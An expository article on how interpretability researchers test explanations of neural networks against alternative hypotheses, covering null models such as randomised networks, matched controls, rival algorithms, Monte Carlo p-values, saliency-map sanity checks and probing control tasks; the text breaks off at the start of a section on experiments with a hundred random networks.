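# Testing Explanations of Neural Networks Against Alternative Hypotheses

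## What it means to test an explanation of a neural network against alternatives

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example after example, until the program performs well. Because nobody chose the numbers by hand, the engineers who built a network can list every multiplication it carries out and still be unable to explain why it translated one sentence correctly and mistranslated the next. Interpretability research tries to explain such behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for explanations in the parts and steps inside the network that produce the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces such work back to the 1980s and earlier.

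Researchers who explain neural networks make a few kinds of claims: that a certain part of the network matters for a behaviour, that a part represents a certain thing, or that the network follows a certain procedure. Each claim rests on a measurement, which supports the claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. To test an explanation against alternatives, a researcher checks whether this condition holds by repeating the measurement on a system where the claim cannot be true, or by working out what a competing explanation implies, and then comparing the results.

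### The parts of a network, and how researchers interfere with them

Most of the networks whose internals researchers study today are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and outputs a revised list. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has twelve layers. *Weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. In a network that estimates house prices, one weight might determine how much an extra bedroom adds. *Activations* are numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single activation, that is large wherever the text has the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Few neurons are this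 selective, and many respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers also study *directions*, which are fixed weighted combinations of many activations.

Inside each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. In "Mary put down the cup because she was tired", a head might carry information about "Mary" to the position of "she". A second kind of component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes through the whole network. Apart from a rescaling step, the total after layer ℓ is

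h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

Because the total is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution without changing the earlier terms, but every later component then receives an altered total.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. In the induction circuit, for example, two attention heads together continue a repeated sequence, so if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, the model predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry".

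A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person then categorises it.

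To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene on it. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. For example, a researcher might set an induction head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes a repeated name. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A researcher might save an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. An *interchange intervention* makes the same kind of swap to test a candidate algorithm. For example, the candidate might be that the network adds three numbers by first summing the first two. On 3 + 4 + 5 the intermediate value would be 7, and on 1 + 1 + 9 it would be 2. If the candidate is right, inserting the second run's intermediate value into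 the first run should change the output from 12 to 2 + 5 = 7. The candidate's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output it implies.

A researcher's conclusion can depend on the choice of intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes a system whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating A by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the signal. But giving A the value it has on input 1 while the system runs on input 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The first intervention suggests that A does nothing, while the second shows that it can affect the output. Trained networks contain a good deal of this redundancy, which is one reason the evidence may fail to single out one explanation. This is known as the problem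 of identifiability.

### The dead salmon

That paper's title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal tied to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. A standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between task and rest, and marks those that pass a threshold. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, applied this analysis to the dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

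Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance is at work. On pure noise, a test at this threshold gives a false positive one time in a thousand, so 8,064 tests produce about eight on average. If the tests were independent, which tests on neighbouring voxels are not, the chance of getting no false positives would be about one in three thousand. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the probability of any false positive, and the other limits the expected proportion of false positives among the voxels marked. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

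The error was common at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, had corrected for multiple tests. Every major software package included the corrections, so they were easy to apply. A reader who knew the arithmetic could have predicted the salmon result without running the experiment. The result discredited one careless way of reading brain images, not brain imaging itself.

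Méloux and colleagues, who posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026, borrow the design of the dead salmon experiment more than its diagnosis. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, to mean a case where a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and the analysis still produces an explanation. They collect reports of such cases for most of the field's methods. Probes, circuit discovery and the alignment of candidate algorithms with networks have all produced plausible findings on networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. In the harder ones, the effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with the same effect in a randomised network. Some of their own probes of the language model BERT showed this pattern.

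The scanner noise from the dead fish had no connection with the photographs, but the activations of a network with random weights do depend on its input. Although the network has learned nothing, it passes the input along in scrambled form, so its activations hold real information about the input. Correcting for chance will not remove that information, which is why the harder cases exist.

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test a finding against "explicit and meaningful alternative computational hypotheses" and report how uncertain it is. AI researchers are well placed to do so because anyone with a copy of a network can randomise its weights in seconds, and several useful comparisons need no more computation than one pass through the network. A neuroscientist cannot scramble the connections of a living brain and scan it again. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with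 a randomised network a low bar.

### Four alternatives and the questions they answer

An imaginary case shows how the comparisons differ. A small transformer takes in strings of eight brackets and outputs whether each string is balanced, meaning that every bracket can be paired, each opening bracket with a later closing one. A researcher claims that the network computes, at each position, how many more brackets have opened than closed, and uses these counts to decide whether the string is balanced. The researcher's evidence is a probe that predicts the count at the last bracket from the activations there with 90% accuracy.

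The weakest alternative is *chance*. In random strings of eight brackets, the final count is zero 27% of the time, so a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "zero" would be right that often. The probe's 90% accuracy is well above this, so the activations carry information about the count. This is expected, because the activations are computed from the string and the string determines the count.

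A stricter test uses a *randomised network* to check whether the result depends on anything the network learned. This is an example of a null model, a system built to lack the mechanism in question, which the researcher analyses by the same method. Here the researcher keeps the architecture, redraws the weights at random and trains a new probe. Attention heads with small random weights spread their attention almost evenly, so they roughly average the preceding tokens, and an average over five opening and three closing brackets differs from an average over four and four. A probe may well recover the count from that difference. If it is right 88% of the time on the random network, compared with 90% on the trained one, training accounts for only two percentage points, and the 63-point gap between 27% and 90% does not measure what the network learned.

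Suppose the trained network does clearly better than the random one. Training has then changed something, but the two networks differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot identify which part is responsible. The researcher now names four attention heads as the counting circuit and ablates them, and the network's accuracy falls from 99% to 70%. This drop should be compared with the drop from ablating a *matched control*, a random component that shares chosen properties with the real one, in this case four other heads from the same layers. If ablating random sets of four lowers accuracy as much, the damage shows only that the network needs its heads. A matched control tests whether the named component is special among comparable ones, so the result depends on which properties are matched. Using the same number of heads but choosing much less active ones would make the test too easy to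 pass.

If ablating a component affects a network more than ablating its controls does, that shows the component is important but not what it does. Hu and colleagues cite an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a particular brain region, the bird's singing breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed other regions downstream, which made the silenced region's own contribution look larger than it was. Ablation in a network carries a similar risk, because later components react to the change and sometimes partly make up for it.

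Testing a claim about what the component does requires a *rival algorithm*, a different procedure that gives the same outputs. For balanced brackets, one rival to counting is to delete every adjacent pair "()", repeat until no such pair remains, and call the string balanced if nothing is left. Counting and deleting give the same answer on every possible string, so the network's answers alone cannot show which one it uses. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. The experimenter takes a balanced string, whose final count is 0, and replaces the part of the activations that holds this count with the corresponding part from a string that leaves four brackets open. If the network counts, its answer should change to "unbalanced". If it deletes pairs, and the count is a by-product that the probe happened to find, its answer should stay the same. A measurable result that differs between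 two hypotheses is called a discriminating prediction.

An alternative explanation can be a crude rule. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines, warns researchers against favouring neat algorithms, because a network will learn any simple rule that predicts well enough. When a network adds long numbers, for example, a table of single-digit sums gives the right digit whenever no 1 has been carried from the column to the right, and the network may learn the table for that reason alone.

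Success on one of the four comparisons, even the most demanding, does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a candidate algorithm can achieve high interchange-intervention accuracy, and look better than its rivals, because the method that matches it to the network is so flexible that it would also have matched it to an untrained network. Researchers therefore have to make each comparison separately, and readers can learn little from a result described as "far above baseline" unless the paper names the baseline.

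### Counting null models

For randomised networks and matched controls there is a simple way to put a number on the comparison, the Monte Carlo test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe or the damage from an ablation, and computes it for the real network or component. The next step is to generate B null models, run the identical analysis on each, and count how many score at least as high as the real one. With b for that count, the p-value is

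p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the real system were just another draw from the same source as the nulls, it would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 scores. The probability that it ranks at least as high as it did is therefore its rank, 1 + b, divided by B + 1.

With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, reached when the real system beats all twenty nulls. If one null matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. If five do, p is 6/21, or about 0.29. Nineteen nulls are enough to reach exactly 0.05, as *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes for the same test in another field.

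People often leave out the added 1, and Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the effect of doing so. Without it, a researcher who sees no null reach the real score reports p = 0, a certainty that no finite number of draws can justify. With twenty nulls and a threshold of 0.05, using b/B gives a significant result whenever b is 0 or 1. If there is no real effect, this happens with probability 2/21, so the false alarm rate is about 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. The error gets worse with many tests. In their genetics example, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove those zeros.

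A researcher who probes all twelve layers of a network runs twelve tests, which raises the same multiple-testing problem as the salmon study. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or roughly 0.0042. Twenty nulls can never produce a p-value that low, however good the finding; it takes at least 239. The test is valid for any number of nulls B, as Méloux and colleagues point out, but B determines the smallest p-value it can produce.

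A small p-value also shows only that the real score would be unusual among the particular nulls used, not how large the difference is. When the nulls are randomised networks, the hypothesis under test is that training made no difference to the score, and few people would have believed that of a network that performs its task well. Rejecting it guards against dead salmons but doesn't establish the mechanism that the researcher has in mind. It helps to report the size of the gap next to the p-value, and to choose nulls that destroy as little as possible beyond the mechanism in question. For example, a researcher can redraw the weights of a single block instead of the whole network, or use a copy of the network from partway through training.

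### Several hypotheses at once

Rival algorithms do not fit this scheme, because nobody can draw them at random. Somebody has to think of them, and the person best placed to do so has usually just thought of a different explanation and become attached to it. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin described this difficulty in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). He wrote that an investigator who finds a satisfying explanation feels "parental affection" for it, then unconsciously collects the facts that agree with it and neglects the others. His remedy was to consider every reasonable explanation from the start, so that the investigator has less reason to favour one.

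The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964). He told scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remained. He considered a conclusion insecure if it excluded nothing. One of his model cases was the 1950s research on whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl found a way to label the strands and showed that they separate.

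Platt's experiments are designed so that a result supporting one hypothesis rules out the other, whereas Chamberlin expected that several hypotheses would often be true together. For example, he attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to old river valleys, excavation by ice and sagging of the earth's crust, so the task was to measure how much each contributed. A neural network can likewise run two procedures at once, like the two copying nodes A and B, and an experiment that shows one of them at work does not exclude the other. Platt's advice therefore suits questions about networks best when the researcher has some reason to think that the proposed procedures cannot both be operating.

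Interpretability took up these ideas late. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers in the field seldom stated what result would count against their claims, and named the lack of concrete null and alternative outcomes as part of the main obstacle. They thought striking pictures made matters worse, since a picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to images of random static. Software that searches for the single image that produces the neuron's strongest response may return a plain grey square, and anyone who judged the neuron by that picture would get it wrong.

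Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that newer causal methods do better by this standard because they more often produce hypotheses that could fail. The paper also describes how such a hypothesis can go untested. For example, a translation model's training data might mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors, and one of the model's neurons might drive the choice of a masculine word. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" would fit those data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would.

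Leavitt and Morcos's case studies included single neurons and saliency maps, which are coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Researchers had already applied saliency maps to medical scans, and many of the studies had no baseline for comparison.

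## Saliency maps compared with maps from randomised networks

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it influenced the network's decision. When a classifier labels a photograph "bird", the map might be bright on the bird and dark on the branch beneath it. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so a map that highlights the bird is easy to accept.

The simplest map uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's score S for a class changes when a pixel x changes slightly:

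E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Backpropagation computes this value for every pixel by working backwards from the score through the layers. Suppose a toy network has two inputs and computes S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Its gradient map is (3, −2), because a small increase in x₁ raises the score by three times as much and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by twice as much. This map consists of the network's weights, so it changes whenever they do. Other methods modify the calculation, often to make the map less grainy, and some of their maps may no longer depend on the weights in this way.

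### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency methods produce different maps for trained and randomised networks. They reasoned that a method that produces the same map for both cannot help anyone debug the trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues' weight test starts with a trained network's saliency map of an image. The researcher replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, computes the map again and compares it with the original, then repeats this with the next layer down also randomised, and so on until the whole network is random. They applied the test in 17 steps to Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and also to small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time, with the others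 intact, gave similar results.

For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. It trained a network on these labels until the network got more than 95% of them right. The network must have memorised them, because it did no better than guessing on new images. The paper then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map is the same for both networks, it cannot be explaining anything about how images relate to their labels.

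They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values, which check whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and HOG similarity compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

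The table gives the results of the weight test. Most of the networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image.

| Method | How it computes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the rate of change of the score at each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients | Map changes |
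| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values on the way back through the layers | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | No change |

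The gradient map again changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation's map changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could have taken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also used a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided backpropagation produced almost identical maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

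### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a single bird, the strongest edges tend to lie on the bird, so its output appears to show what the classifier relied on. The similarity gave researchers a good reason to stop judging maps by eye.

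Adebayo and colleagues used a network with one 3 × 3 filter to work out why edges appear. The network applies the filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a uniform area such as clear sky, either all nine results are positive or none are, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are positive and others are not, so the gradient differs there. This happens whatever numbers the filter contains, so even an untrained network can produce a map with visible edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

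A trained network's maps can therefore resemble a random network's partly because both networks have the same architecture and receive the same image. Most of the later dispute is about how much of the similarity this explains.

### Signs and black pixels

The dispute began before the full paper appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, reported that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that for their method the similarity came from how the workshop paper measured it.

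Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a blank one. If the blank image is black, every black pixel scores exactly zero for any network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so maps of it from any two networks agree on most pixels. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the expected rank correlation is 3z/(1 + z + z²), or about 0.98 at z = 0.8.

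When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but it levelled off at around 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the same multiplication. If an image is multiplied by two different sets of random numbers, the absolute values of the results have a correlation of 0.424. The baseline correlation is zero when a map is compared with noise, but it can be much higher when two maps come from the same image. With the signs kept, the correlation between the maps fell to zero.

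The full paper reported results with and without signs, which is why its conclusion about integrated gradients is mixed. The objection is a weak defence of guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the image. It also does not help someone who sees a bird in an unsigned map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

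### When the right answer is the same for both networks

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good saliency map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network that responds to the digit may well produce a similar map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that in such cases the similarity can't be used to judge the method, because it results from the choice of task.

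They designed tasks that require a trained network to rely on a specific feature of the image. In one, they removed the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the removal. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in every task. In the photograph task, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one.

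These tasks serve as positive controls, since the designers know what a correct map looks like, and they refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't rule out the narrower criticism that it ignores the late layers, which turn what the network has detected into a decision between classes. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with wholly random ones, so a method that responds to the early layers and ignores the late ones could pass.

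Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found this weakness in a family of methods that includes guided backpropagation and most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the final score backwards among the inputs. They also showed, without using a random network, that a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

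This version of LRP fails because it multiplies by a table of non-negative numbers at each layer, and a long chain of such multiplications produces nearly the same ratios from different starting values. Take the rule that turns a pair (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b). Three applications turn (1, 0) into (13, 8) and (0, 1) into (8, 5), so the ratios are now 1.625 and 1.6. In the same way, the choice between cat and spaniel hardly affects the map by the time the calculation reaches the pixels. DeepLIFT, the one method of this type that passed, mixes positive and negative contributions, and it failed too when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, connected with the negative values it discards.

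### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, began by blurring the image regions that each method rated most important and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this measure, although the weight test had ranked the gradient methods higher.

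One explanation is that noisy maps score well on the weight test. SSIM contains a term for how two patches vary together, and this term is close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returned new random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks look somewhat like noise, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

The order of randomisation also matters, because the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the cascade. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and an accurate map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed a neuron with random weights, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues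 derived a formula showing that, when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches it at most about 3% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should also have stayed similar.

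They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map but cannot rank the methods that pass, which undermines rankings based on similarity scores. It also means that some resemblance partway through the cascade need not count against a method. The resemblance in the X-ray maps still counts against the method, because those maps came from a network with no trained layers left.

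### Revised tests and recent results

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network's layers starting from the input. Gradient methods did worse once averaging removed their noise, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed. The SSIM gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

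Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of each map, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and computes

(ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network).

Static already has high entropy and gains none when the network is randomised, so noise no longer scores well. On this measure, guided backpropagation overtook the plain gradient. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no test. However, all scored poorly in absolute terms, and some occasionally ranked below random maps. The measure also has a bias of its own, because it is based on the assumption that a random network should produce a more complex map. A map that turned completely blank would score −1, the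 lowest possible value, even though it had responded to the change in weights.

Randomised networks can produce blank maps. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the original cascading randomisation to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and the maps from every method collapsed completely once the randomisation reached the layers that first process the input. When the whole model was randomised, three of the four methods returned almost constant maps. This is a clear pass, and the late collapse fits what Binder and colleagues wrote about intact lower layers.

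In other recent work, whether a map passes the test depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in importance map. After full randomisation, the overlap between the top tenth of image patches in the new and original maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, but the maps' cosine similarity was still 0.963. By cosine similarity alone, the map would seem to fail. However, cosine similarity is close to 1 for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) have their highest values at different pixels, but their cosine similarity is 0.997. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and found that maps from a variant of LRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56.

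A method may lose some of what the weights contribute when it reduces its calculation to a saliency map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which methods pass importance back through a network, and finds that these routes differ between trained and randomised networks even where the maps look alike.

Researchers who distrust randomisation can instead measure how the output changes when they alter pixels, as Binder and colleagues did, but such measures have problems too. A popular one, faithfulness correlation, checks whether altering the pixels with high scores changes the output most. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied it to 13 methods on eight networks and found that it did little to distinguish the methods. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that across 14 methods and 10 architectures, the measure's results were indistinguishable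 from noise wherever it could be computed.

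## Probes compared with random networks and arbitrary labels

Suppose a probe reads the activations of a language model's sixth layer and labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech with 97% accuracy. The network may have computed the part of speech from the rest of the sentence. Or the information may already have been in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. "The" has the same part of speech everywhere, so a network needs no further computation to identify it. Or the probe itself may have learned the task, by memorising which part of speech goes with which word in its training examples.

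Researchers train the same probe on the embeddings alone, or on a network with random layers, to test whether the original network's layers contributed anything. They also train it on meaningless labels to see how much the probe can do by itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, called a set of meaningless labels a control task. For English part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and applied it wherever the word occurred. "Run" might count as an adjective both in "they run" and in "a long run". A probe can get such labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

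selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but could memorise far more, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. (Flexible alignment maps raise a similar problem for candidate algorithms.) Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

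A control task tests for one shortcut, so researchers have to design it around the one they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

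Some random-label controls are too easy to pass. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy, while a probe trained on random labels did no better than chance. The paper concludes that the first probe was reading out information rather than doing extra computation. But random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe would have stayed at chance. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word a fixed random label. Because words recur in new sentences, a probe that memorises their labels scores above chance on the test set.

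### Random encoders

A random encoder is a network with untrained weights that turns text into activations. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared a random encoder with networks trained on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word. When the probes were trained on all the available data, the random encoder scored within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on parts of speech, and within 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network and below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

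Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the untrained network were memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activations at a given position. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. Training had made the exact neighbours harder to recover, while making the grammar easier to learn from a few examples.

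The conclusion also depends on which weights are random. If the trained embeddings stay in place, the comparison tests only whether the layers above them contributed anything. *No Training Required* (2019) built sentence representations by applying random functions to trained word embeddings, and got surprisingly good results on standard classification tasks. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings. A linear probe on its output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers.

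### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Accuracy doesn't show how much data a probe needed or how complex it had to be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for both. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

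In one version, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per tag. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on that block. Each label in the next block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag, so a label takes 0.15 bits if p is 90% and 3.3 bits if p is 10%. They retrain the probe after each block, and the description length is the total number of bits sent. If the activations have a clear structure that matches the labels, the probe becomes accurate early and the total stays small.

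On ELMo's embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), because a control tag depends only on the word, while a real one depends partly on context. Yet sending the control labels took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. This description length also separated trained from random networks. On a larger dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with a description length of 192 kilobits, while a probe on a random replacement for that layer reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The description length for the embeddings alone was 462 kilobits, so even random layers made the task easier, because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

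Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole attempt to separate what the activations encode from what the probe learned. They defined the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. Computation on a sentence S cannot add information about its tags, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). And if the network gives every sentence different activations, as BERT almost certainly does, then someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so no information is lost either. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much grammar in BERT's activations as in the sentence itself. On this view a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available,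 because a weaker one only underestimates the information.

They also criticised control tasks directly. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly requires memory. A high control score also depends on the activations, because the probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can identify the word from them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that scored 74% on a control task. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

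Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with a measure of how much more information a probe could extract from BERT's activations than from embeddings that ignore context. The probe extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. It extracted more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

They show that probe accuracy can't measure how much information a network has added, because a network never adds information about its input. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but complain that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction. Most researchers who use probes are interested in ease of extraction, because a later layer can do only limited computation on what it receives. Description length is one way to measure it, though the result still depends on the type of probe.

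### Three comparisons with a hundred random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, using the Monte Carlo test described earlier. They scored every probe by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, until each tenth had served as the test set.

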